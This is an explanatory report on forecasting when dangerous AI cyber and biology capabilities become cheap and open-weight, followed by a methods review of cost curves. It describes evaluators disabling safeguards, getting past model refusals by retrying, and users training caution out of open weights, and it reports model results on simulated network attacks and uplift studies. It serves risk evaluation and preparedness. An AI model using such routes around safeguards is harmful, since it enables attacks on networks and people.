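# Forecasting when dangerous frontier AI capabilities become cheap and widely available

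## What is being forecast and how to state it precisely

Forecasting the spread of AI capabilities means estimating when something that only the newest and most expensive models can do will become cheap, and when models that anyone can download will be able to do it. The forecasts matter most for abilities that could help people do harm, chiefly breaking into computer systems and making biological weapons. They estimate how much time those who run networks, hospitals and DNA synthesis companies have to prepare before such an ability reaches people who would misuse it.

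The forecasting problem arises because training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while matching a result that somebody has already reached keeps getting cheaper. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. But training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) collect these figures in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and offer a simple model that explains both trends. A fixed capability is a level of ability that is held constant, such as solving a specified test at a specified success rate, and the forecaster tracks its cost over time.

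### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Anyone who has the weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Most frontier models are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers use the model through an interface the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban a customer, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

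*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that nobody can undo an open release because people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private systems that no one monitors. Monitoring and bans stop working because they depend on control over access. The only safeguard left is the caution trained into the model, which users who have the weights can often train out again. Sometimes the model has little caution to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model refused none of them.

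A developer can still act before it publishes a model's weights, but only once per model. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ahead of publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain the two cost trends with a single curve of performance against money. A developer with *i* dollars can buy *H*(*i*) of compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training with that compute produces a model of performance *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)), where performance is something directly measurable, such as the model's error on text it has not seen. Better chips raise *H* and better algorithms raise *A*, so the whole curve shifts from year to year.

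The shift lowers the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, so more people can afford to do it, which is the access effect. It also lets a developer train a better model on the same budget, which is the performance effect. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) analyzed both effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz and colleagues later extended them to compute.

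Better chips and algorithms roughly account for the fall in the cost of reaching 93% accuracy on ImageNet, from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, those rates give a factor of 4 from chips and about 40 from algorithms, or 160 together, which would reduce $1,000 to about $6.

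Pilz and colleagues then place three actors on the curve. A large compute investor spends heavily in order to lead. A secondary actor, say a big company that builds AI into its products, makes serious investments without trying to lead. The third is an individual or a small research group with very little money. Some "Capability X" appears once performance passes a threshold:

- At *t* = 0 nobody can train a model that has X.
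- At *t* = 1 the large investor can.
- At *t* = 2 the secondary actor can as well.
- At *t* = 3 the individual can, and by then the large investor's models are far beyond X.

The lag between two actors depends on the ratio of their budgets. If the cost of X falls by a constant percentage each year (the general form of Moore's law), an actor with budget *b* trails one with budget *B* by ln(*B*/*b*) / ln(*r*) years, where *r* is the factor by which the cost falls annually. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio, enormous differences in money become fairly modest differences in time. The ImageNet rates imply an *r* of about 3.6, so a company with $5 million would trail one with $100 million by a little over two years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 would trail it by about seven. These numbers are only an illustration, since the budgets are invented and the rate is for image classifiers.

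The largest investor therefore normally encounters each dangerous capability first, which is what makes advance warning possible. Pilz and colleagues note two weaknesses in this rule. First, some dangerous capabilities may arise in small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a model from the same year. Second, a developer that does not test thoroughly may miss a capability in its own model, so the public, including malicious users, could discover it first.

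The difference between performance and capability also affects any cost curve. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, while a capability such as solving programming problems may appear abruptly. A forecaster can therefore predict the curve correctly but misjudge the point on it at which the dangerous capability appears.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that every actor has the same algorithms, and that actors use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all of these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithmic advances secret, which lengthens the wait for everyone else. Publishing model weights shortens it. Once any developer able to train a model with Capability X publishes the weights, the hobbyist needs only a machine to run the model on, and no longer has to wait seven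 years for training to become affordable. For capabilities that spread this way, the date of wide availability depends much less on what individuals can afford to train than on when the first developer willing to publish catches up.

### Fixed-capability targets and the adaptation buffer

Policy can target the frontier, meaning whatever the best models are at the time, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that people often confuse the two. Someone who wants to know how fast AI is advancing, or to limit how many players can build the largest computing clusters, can concentrate on a handful of expensive systems, and this work does not get harder merely because older abilities get cheaper. But the number of systems that reach a fixed level of capability grows every year.

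Toner compares controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Uranium controls work because a bomb needs a large amount of highly enriched uranium. If the required quantity and enrichment kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Because misuse in cyber and biology requires a fixed level of capability, Toner doubts that restricting access can work indefinitely, though others dispute this.

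Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer instead, which is the time between learning that a misusable capability is coming and its becoming widely available. Defenders can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability somewhat or by recognising earlier that the capability is coming. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when the essay appeared, because OpenAI had written about its Deep Research system that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

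Other writers measure from different starting points. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, counts from the first demonstration of a capability. AISI measures "preparation time" from the release of a closed model to the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well, which is the open-weight lag. Toner's buffer is longer than this lag if somebody foresees the capability before any model has it, and shorter if the developer overlooks the capability for the first few months. A claim that defenders have "six months" is therefore unclear unless it includes the starting point.

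### Four costs

"Cheap" is at least as hard to define as "available", because people use it for four different quantities that can change at different rates. Two of them involve tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Developers charge by the token.

| Cost | Who pays it | Examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The developer, once | GPT-3: at least $4.6 million. GPT-4: reportedly up to $100 million | Pilz and colleagues |
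| A million tokens | The user, on every request | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: about $0.85. GLM-5.2: $0.46. DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.012 | Calculated from the run costs of AISI |
| A solved task | The user, failures included | Opus 4.6: $15.17, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5: $12.50, against $0.28 for V4-Pro | AISI |
| A machine to run the model privately | A user who wants no outsider to see the requests | Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion parameters to hold in memory | Maier |

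Training cost determines who can develop a capability from scratch. Once a publisher openly releases a model, others can use its capabilities without paying that cost.

The price per million tokens is the easiest measure to look up, but it is a poor guide to what an attack costs because models differ in how many tokens they need and how often they fail. In AISI's simulated attacks, a budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro was therefore about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token, but about 45 times cheaper per solved task. GLM-5.2, by contrast, was 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 per token and 2.5 times cheaper per solved task. Some of the gap between the two measures may arise because the token figures are for long simulated attacks and the task figures are for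 shorter exercises.

AISI compared costs per task only where both models succeeded every time. On harder tasks, failed attempts can account for most of the cost. The cost per solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $85 an attempt and succeeds six times in ten therefore costs about $142 per solved task, while a model with cheaper tokens that costs $46 an attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs $460, about three times as much.

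Anyone being able to download a model is a different event from anyone being able to run it at home, and the two may be years apart because of the hardware required. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any gaming card has. An attacker can rent suitable hardware or use a company that hosts the model, but a hosting company can in principle look at what its customers are doing.

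### Turning "available to anyone" into an event

A forecast needs an event that two people who disagree about AI would both recognise once it had happened. To turn "cheaply available to anyone" into such an event, the forecaster has to specify the task, the success rate, the price ceiling, the hardware, the user's skill and the treatment of safeguards. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) is a good example of how to state the first three. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection.

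The choice of task alone can change a forecast date by months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short exercises that test single skills. On long simulated attacks, it matched only a model from nearly seven months earlier.

Stating a spending limit matters just as much, because the length of task a model can handle can vary about threefold with its budget. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million.

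*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a useful picture of how the user's skill matters. Each actor stands on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, training, materials or access, and a harmful outcome lies behind a gate at some height. AI adds rungs to the ladder. The same model may get a trained expert to the gate but leave a novice well below it, so a test of dangerous capability has to specify the outcome, the actor and the particular bottleneck that the model removes. The paper also recommends that testers record the human help and physical constraints that remain.

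A forecast needs an explicit rule for safeguards because testers handle them differently. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), switched off the system-level safeguards of closed American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. For open-weight models, the sensible rule is to assume that the user has removed every safeguard that can be removed, and to include the cost of removal in the price.

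The event should be dated to when the model's weights became downloadable, even if the developer offered the model through its own service earlier or the test that proves the capability comes months later. For example, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The one exception is when better software around a model makes it more capable long after its release, in which case the right date is when that software became public. Effective use may come later still, so *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, includes a separate delay between publication and use.

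### A question for cyber

"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert some 20 hours. A question built on it could run:

> On what date will the public first be able to download a model that completes "The Last Ones" in at least 12 of 20 attempts? Each attempt may use at most 100 million tokens, and the rented computing may cost at most $200 per completed attack. The model may be modified in any way, but no human may help it after the opening instruction.

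The event would already have happened if its definition required only a one-in-ten success rate and set no price ceiling. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six and seven. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 45%, which is a reason to require at least twenty attempts.

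Kimi K3 looks much further behind on a different task, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the software that powers the Chrome browser into a working attack. It reached the most severe milestone, running code of the attacker's choosing, on none of 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has probably changed the answer again. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matches a closed model of June 2026 on three simulated networks with stronger defences. It may already meet the 12-in-20 version of the question, so a forecaster should test it on that version before forecasting when a model will meet it.

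Other changes make the date later. If the model must run on one gaming card, Kimi K3 does not qualify at any success rate. If the network must have people defending it, "The Last Ones" cannot show whether a model qualifies, because it has no active defenders, does not penalize setting off alarms, and starts with the attacker already inside. If closed models count, the one-in-ten event came earlier, since four of them had completed the attack before Kimi K3 did, but users would then have to get past the developer's safeguards to use the capability.

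### A question for biology

In biology, nobody can test the harmful outcome itself, so the forecast event has to be defined by performance on a harmless substitute task. That performance has to be measured for people as well as models. The relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it.

> On what date will the public first be able to download a model that meets the following test? In a randomised trial with at least 300 participants, people with no laboratory training use the model with its safeguards removed, spending no more than $100 each on model use. The model meets the test if they complete a multistage procedure on a harmless organism at least twice as often as people with the internet alone.

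The forecast depends mostly on the words "complete a procedure". If the question were about writing a plausible protocol, frontier models would already have passed. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet-only group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% of the other group did.) Open-weight models trail frontier models by months, so they have probably reached this level too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found models ahead of PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, so models have also passed the even looser test of giving better answers than specialists.

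In actual laboratory work, however, a 153-participant trial that CSIS also cites found that mid-2025 frontier models had no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Still, one word in the question determines whether it describes an event that has already happened or one that nobody had demonstrated with the models of 2025.

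The price ceiling hardly matters here, though it is important in cyber, because someone attempting the procedure also needs materials, equipment and weeks of practice, and cheaper tokens do not reduce those requirements. The choice of actor matters a great deal. In a study that CSIS describes, expert researchers used specially tuned models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and found that 16 worked. A question about well-equipped laboratories would have to start from that result, and it could be resolved years before the same question about novices.

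## Fitting a curve to falling costs

Engineers and economists have been extrapolating falling costs since the 1930s, for aircraft, chemicals, computer chips and solar panels. Their methods suit anything whose cost people can measure in the same unit every year, but good units are scarce. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treats the kilowatt-hour as a good unit and the television set as a bad one, because televisions have improved so much that an old set and a new one are hardly the same product. A fixed capability is more like the kilowatt-hour. Completing "The Last Ones" in 12 of 20 attempts is the same achievement in any year, so a forecaster can follow its cost without correcting for quality.

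### The candidate rules

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compare the main rules that researchers have proposed for the cost of one unit, *c*, after inflation:

| Rule | Formula | What the forecaster must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | *c* = *c*₀ exp(−*μt*) | A date |
| Wright's law | *c* = *c*₀ *Z*⁻ᵇ | Cumulative production |
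| Goddard's law | *c* = *c*₀ *Q*⁻ˢ | Annual production |
| Nordhaus (Wright and Moore combined) | *c* = *c*₀ *Z*⁻ᵇ exp(−*at*) | A date and cumulative production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (Wright and Goddard combined) | *c* = *c*₀ *Z*⁻ᵇ *Q*⁻ˢ | Cumulative and annual production |

Here *t* is the number of years since the record began, *Q* is the number of units made in a year, and *Z* is the total number ever made (cumulative production). The constant *c*₀ sets the starting level. The parameters *μ*, *b*, *s* and *a* measure how steeply the cost falls, and the forecaster estimates them from past data.

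Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of the law describes cost. If *μ* is 0.10, the cost is multiplied by exp(−0.10), or 0.905, each year, so it falls by 9.5% a year. In this form, the rate does not depend on anything people can control, such as research spending or output.

Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, proposed in 1936 that the cost of an airplane falls as a factory builds more of them. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number built, *Z*, multiplies the cost per unit by 2⁻ᵇ. The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. (Some writers make *b* itself negative, so the learning rate becomes 1 − 2ᵇ, as in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026).) The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which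 people get better at making a thing by making it and never forget what they have learned.

Under Goddard's law, the whole fall in costs comes from economies of scale and none of it from learning. If a factory halved its output, its costs would go back up under Goddard's law but keep falling, more slowly, under Wright's law.

The combined rules are more realistic, since costs surely fall for more than one reason, but they are risky to forecast with because each extra parameter lets the curve fit more of the noise in past data. Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus rule from their final comparison because it fitted the past well but produced large, erratic errors on years outside the data used to fit it.

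### A learning rate worked through

Solar panels are a convenient example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, the world had 0.3 megawatts of solar panels in 1976, when they cost $106.09 per watt, and 578,553 megawatts in 2019, when they cost about $0.377 per watt.

Capacity grew by a factor of about 1.93 million, or 20.9 doublings, while the price fell by a factor of 281. The exponent *b* is the logarithm of the price factor divided by the logarithm of the capacity factor, or 5.64 / 14.47 = 0.39. Each doubling of capacity therefore multiplied the price by 2⁻⁰·³⁹, or 0.76, a learning rate of about 24%.

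The last step is easy to get wrong. Our World in Data gets 19.3% from the same figures because it uses 0.31 as the exponent, but 0.31 is the proportion by which the price rises going back one doubling (1/0.76 = 1.31). The mistake happens to bring the result close to 20.2%, the average the site quotes from a review of published studies.

Real differences between studies come from the choice of data and method. The calculation above uses only the first and last years, while a regression also uses the years in between. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) fitted year-to-year changes over 41 years and found a *b* of 0.38, a learning rate of 23%. A difference of a few percentage points in the learning rate matters over a long extrapolation. After ten more doublings, the cost falls to 11% of the original at a learning rate of 20%,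 and to 6% at 24%.

### Why Wright's law and Moore's law usually agree

The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two rules can be the same curve. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that *Z* = *Z*₀ exp(*gt*). Putting this into Wright's law gives

*c* = *c*₀ *Z*₀⁻ᵇ exp(−*bgt*),

which is Moore's law with *μ* = *bg*. The solar data of Lafond and colleagues fit this closely. They estimated *b* at 0.380 and *g* at 0.318, whose product is 0.121, and when they estimated *μ* separately from the prices alone they also got 0.121. Nagy and colleagues had already found that the identity holds well across 62 technologies.

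It holds so widely because production tends to grow roughly exponentially, and because adding up production over many years smooths out its fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation for this smoothing. If production grows at a rate *g* with yearly swings of size *σ*, the growth of cumulative production swings by only *σ* times the square root of tanh(*g*/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For a product whose output grows by 10% a year with swings of 20 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production swings by about 4.5 points. Cumulative production plotted over time on a logarithmic scale therefore looks much like a straight line, so it is seldom possible to tell from past data which rule is right.

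Sahal's identity also explains some strange learning rates. Since *b* is roughly *μ*/*g*, it becomes very large when production barely grows. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the cost measure for American milk fell by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by 0.7% a year, and the fitted *b* of 2.6 implies a learning rate of 83%. Cumulative production takes a century to double at that pace, so the high learning rate is not evidence that dairy farmers learn faster than makers of solar panels.

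### When production changes course

The two rules give different forecasts once production stops growing at its old rate. In the solar example, *b* is 0.39 and cumulative production has been growing by 40% a year. Over the next ten years, Moore's law gives a cost reduction of 73% whatever happens to production. Wright's law gives the same reduction if the old growth continues, but 90% if cumulative production starts growing by 80% a year. It gives only 41% if annual production levels off at its latest value, and no reduction if a ban stops production altogether.

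Forecasters of solar costs now have to deal with this problem. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Moore's law, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, and under Wright's law, with plausible scenarios for slower growth, it would cost $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this gap small compared with the general uncertainty of a forecast that far ahead, and they regard the choice between the rules as an open question.

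The same study describes another way a curve can bend. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to put up. The sum of a falling cost and a constant one does not keep falling exponentially, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. A single curve fitted to the total would miss that floor, but separate forecasts for each component would capture it. The same applies to any AI-assisted task that also takes human labour or laboratory materials.

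### Does production cause the fall?

A correlation between rising production and falling costs cannot establish that production causes the fall. This matters to policymakers, who are drawn to Wright's law because it appears to let them lower costs by subsidising production or keep them high by restricting it. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives two reasons why the correlation is not enough. Lower prices attract buyers, so falling costs can cause rising production. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own history, such as inventions borrowed from other industries. A regression could in principle account for these outside reasons by including a time trend, but cumulative production usually follows a time trend so closely that the regression cannot reliably separate the two effects.

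A model by the economist William Nordhaus can be used to calculate how much the correlation between production and cost might mislead a forecaster. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production. Demand grows by 20% a year on its own and by another 1% for every 1% fall in price. Production then grows by 30% a year, and a forecaster who fits Wright's law will find an entirely spurious *b* of 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. That is a learning rate of 21%, about what early studies found for aircraft.

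To get around the problem, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, with little regard to price. Output rose sharply and then fell, so cumulative production did not follow a smooth exponential. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per vehicle kept falling. Wright's law implies this continued fall, which counts against Goddard's law.

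Overall, they found that experience and time contributed about equally to falling costs. The time trend accounted for a third of the fall in labour per unit across 152 monthly records of ships, aircraft and vehicles, 60% of the fall in cost across 523 military products, and 54% of the fall in contract prices across seven branches of the War Department. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that the two mattered in roughly similar proportions. Our World in Data cites the study as evidence that experience drove prices down, though the study found a similar contribution from time.

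The even split is an average over very different products, and it depends on guesses about how much each industry had produced before the war. Other reasonable guesses raise the time trend's share to as much as 70%. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when each branch had its own time trend, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule the effect out. Evidence from outside the war also suggests that costs can fall without much production. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and others that found exponential cost declines in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

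The wartime result suggests that restricting production would slow a fall in cost but not stop it. In the solar example, if time and experience each accounted for half of the past decline, costs would fall by about 60% over ten years of flat production, compared with 41% under Wright's law and 73% under Moore's law.

### Trend line or random walk

Having chosen a rule, the forecaster still has to decide how to treat the scatter of real costs around it. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the cost, which turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. The traditional method is to fit a trend line with noise:

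*y*(*t*) = *y*(0) − *μt* + *e*(*t*),

where *e*(*t*) is a random deviation that affects year *t* only. Farmer and Lafond prefer a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) − *μ* + *n*(*t*).

Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, falls by the average amount *μ* (the drift), and receives a random shock *n*(*t*). Writing this out from the beginning gives

*y*(*t*) = *y*(0) − *μt* + *n*(1) + *n*(2) + … + *n*(*t*),

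so every past shock is still present in today's cost.

If a shortage has pushed the price well above the trend line, the trend-line model predicts a return to the line next year, while the random walk predicts a decline from the current price. Nagy and colleagues used trend lines, partly because researchers had traditionally stated the rules in that form. Their forecast for solar electricity began with a sudden drop because rising material costs had lifted recent prices above the line.

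Most cost records are too short for a statistical test to distinguish between the two models. Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk because it forecast better on average, especially over short horizons, and because one can calculate how its errors grow with the horizon.

In the random walk model, the best estimate of the drift is the average yearly change in *y*. Adding up the yearly changes cancels every value except the first and last, so the estimated slope is the total fall in *y* divided by the number of years. An unusual price at either end of the record therefore changes the slope of the whole forecast, while one in the middle has no effect on it.

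### How wide the error bars should be

Suppose the record contains *m* yearly changes and the forecaster wants the cost *τ* years ahead. The forecast is the latest value of *y* minus *μ̂τ*, where *μ̂* is the estimated drift. Subtracting the forecast from what actually happens leaves an error of

*E* = *τ*(*μ̂* − *μ*) + *n*(*t* + 1) + … + *n*(*t* + *τ*).

The forecast error is therefore the error in the estimated slope times the number of years forecast, plus the sum of the shocks over those years. Let *K* be the standard deviation of one year's shock.

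- **Future shocks.** There are *τ* of them, each with variance *K*². If they are independent, their variances add up to *K*²*τ*.
- **The slope.** The estimate *μ̂* is an average of *m* yearly changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying an error by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*², which gives *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

Past shocks determine the mistake about the slope, and they are independent of future ones, so the total variance is the sum:

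Variance of *E* = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* term would remain even if the forecaster knew the slope perfectly. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from not knowing the slope exactly, and it shrinks as the record grows. It is small compared with the *τ* term when the horizon is much shorter than the record, equals it when the horizon is as long as the record, and exceeds it at longer horizons.

Short records also make forecasts less certain because the forecaster must estimate *K* from them. Five yearly changes from a calm period, for example, could give an estimate that is far too low. Farmer and Lafond account for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails when there are few observations. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², then rises by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This factor is 1.07 for 33 yearly changes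 and 2 for five. With three or fewer, the expected squared error is not finite.

The table gives the factor, above or below the forecast, within which the actual cost should lie 95% of the time. It uses a *K* of 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels.

| Yearly changes on record | Two years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 33 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

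If the ten-year forecast is $1 and the record covers five yearly changes, the 95% range runs from about 10 cents to almost $10. The forecast is the median, so the actual cost is as likely to be above it as below.

Collecting prices every month improves the estimate of *K*, but it does not make up for a short record, because the slope still depends on the first price, the last price and the number of years between them.

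All of this assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In practice, a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind, which statisticians call positive autocorrelation. This may be partly an artefact of using annual averages, since averaging a random walk over each year is enough to create autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond model the autocorrelation by letting each year's change include a fraction *θ* of the previous year's shock. Because shocks then carry over, the error bars have to be wider. For long records and horizons, the variance of the forecast errors is multiplied by about (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²).

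Each technology's record is too short to estimate *θ* reliably, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them. The average of the separate estimates was 0.25, but they needed 0.63 to match the errors they found when testing the method on past data. The higher value nearly doubles the variance. For solar panels with 33 yearly changes, it widens the ten-year range from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 4.4.

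### Error bars for experience curves

Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law. They replaced the constant drift with one that depends on how fast cumulative production grows. If *x* is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = −*b*[*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1)] + *η*(*t*),

where *η*(*t*) is a shock with standard deviation *σ*. The variance of the forecast error becomes

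*σ*²(*τ* + *G*²/*S*).

*G* is the total growth in *x* over the forecast period, and *S* is the sum of the squared yearly growth figures in the past record. If *x* grows by the same amount every year, in both the past record and the forecast period, *G*²/*S* reduces to *τ*²/*m*, as in the formula for Moore's law. If future growth is half of past growth, that term is a quarter as large, because the error in *b* is multiplied by less growth. Uneven past growth also reduces the term, because the effect of production on costs is easier to estimate when growth varies. The effect is hardest to estimate when growth is smoothly exponential, which is the usual case.

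When Lafond and colleagues assumed that solar panel production would keep growing at its old rate, the two methods gave almost identical forecasts. Wright's law had slightly smaller shocks (0.145 against 0.153) and slightly narrower error bars. Lafond and colleagues also allowed for autocorrelation, with an average value of 0.19, which raises the variance by roughly a third.

These error bars are too narrow for most practical purposes, however, because the formula treats future production as known. With solar's *b* of 0.38, a forecaster who overestimates cumulative production by a factor of two will predict a cost about 23% too low from that error alone. Past production can be uncertain too. Records often begin after an industry has started, so Lafond and colleagues estimated the earlier output by assuming it grew at the same rate as the later output.

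### Which rule to use

A forecaster who has costs with dates, and no reason to expect a change in the production trend, should use Moore's law as a random walk with drift, starting from the latest cost and using the longest consistent record available. Wright's law would give nearly the same answer but take much more work. Goddard's law is a poor choice here because Nagy and colleagues found that it performed worse than the alternatives at short horizons.

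Wright's law is worth the extra data when production is about to speed up or stall, or when the forecaster wants to know what a subsidy or restriction would do. The forecaster should then run several production scenarios and report the range of results. It is also sensible to try a combined rule that divides the fall in cost between time and experience in a proportion fixed in advance, such as half each, rather than estimated from a short record. If the conclusion changes with that proportion, the forecast depends on how much of the fall each one causes, which the data have not established.

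For AI, Moore's law is usually easier to fit to the available data. AISI's costs per solved task, for instance, are for models with known release dates, but there is no matching series for production, and it is not obvious whether to measure production in tokens, chips or trained models.

A record for a fixed AI capability may cover only two or three years, too few to estimate *K* from yearly changes, but *K* can instead be estimated from other technologies. Among the 53 that Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster were also noisier, with *K* roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76*μ*. A technology whose cost halves every year has a *μ* of 0.69, which gives a *K* of about 0.55, more than three times the value for solar panels. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with a *μ* of 0.84 and a *K* of 0.83. Applying the formula to anything that gets cheaper faster than that means extrapolating beyond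 their data.

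## How accurate cost curves have been for other technologies

The error bars in the previous section come from a model of how costs change, so forecasters need to know whether real costs have stayed inside them. Researchers check this by hindcasting. They choose a past date, fit a rule to the data available by then, forecast the following years and compare the forecasts with what happened. Then they move the date forward a year and repeat the test.

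### Comparing the rules

Nagy and colleagues compared the rules on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, energy and computer hardware, with unbroken annual records of 10 to 39 years. For each starting year, they fitted every rule to all the earlier data. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of three times the actual cost counted the same as a forecast of one third of it.

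Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The difference between them appeared at long horizons and was borderline statistically significant. The rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which has an extra parameter, also did worse at long horizons.

They found that the square root of the logarithmic error rises linearly, by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast horizon. If, for example, this root error starts at 0.2 in base-10 logarithms, squaring it gives 0.04, which is an error of about 10%. Ten years further out, the root error is 0.45 and the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.6. After twenty years, it is 0.70, a factor of about 3. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error spanning 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a span of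 0.4 to 11 cents.

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

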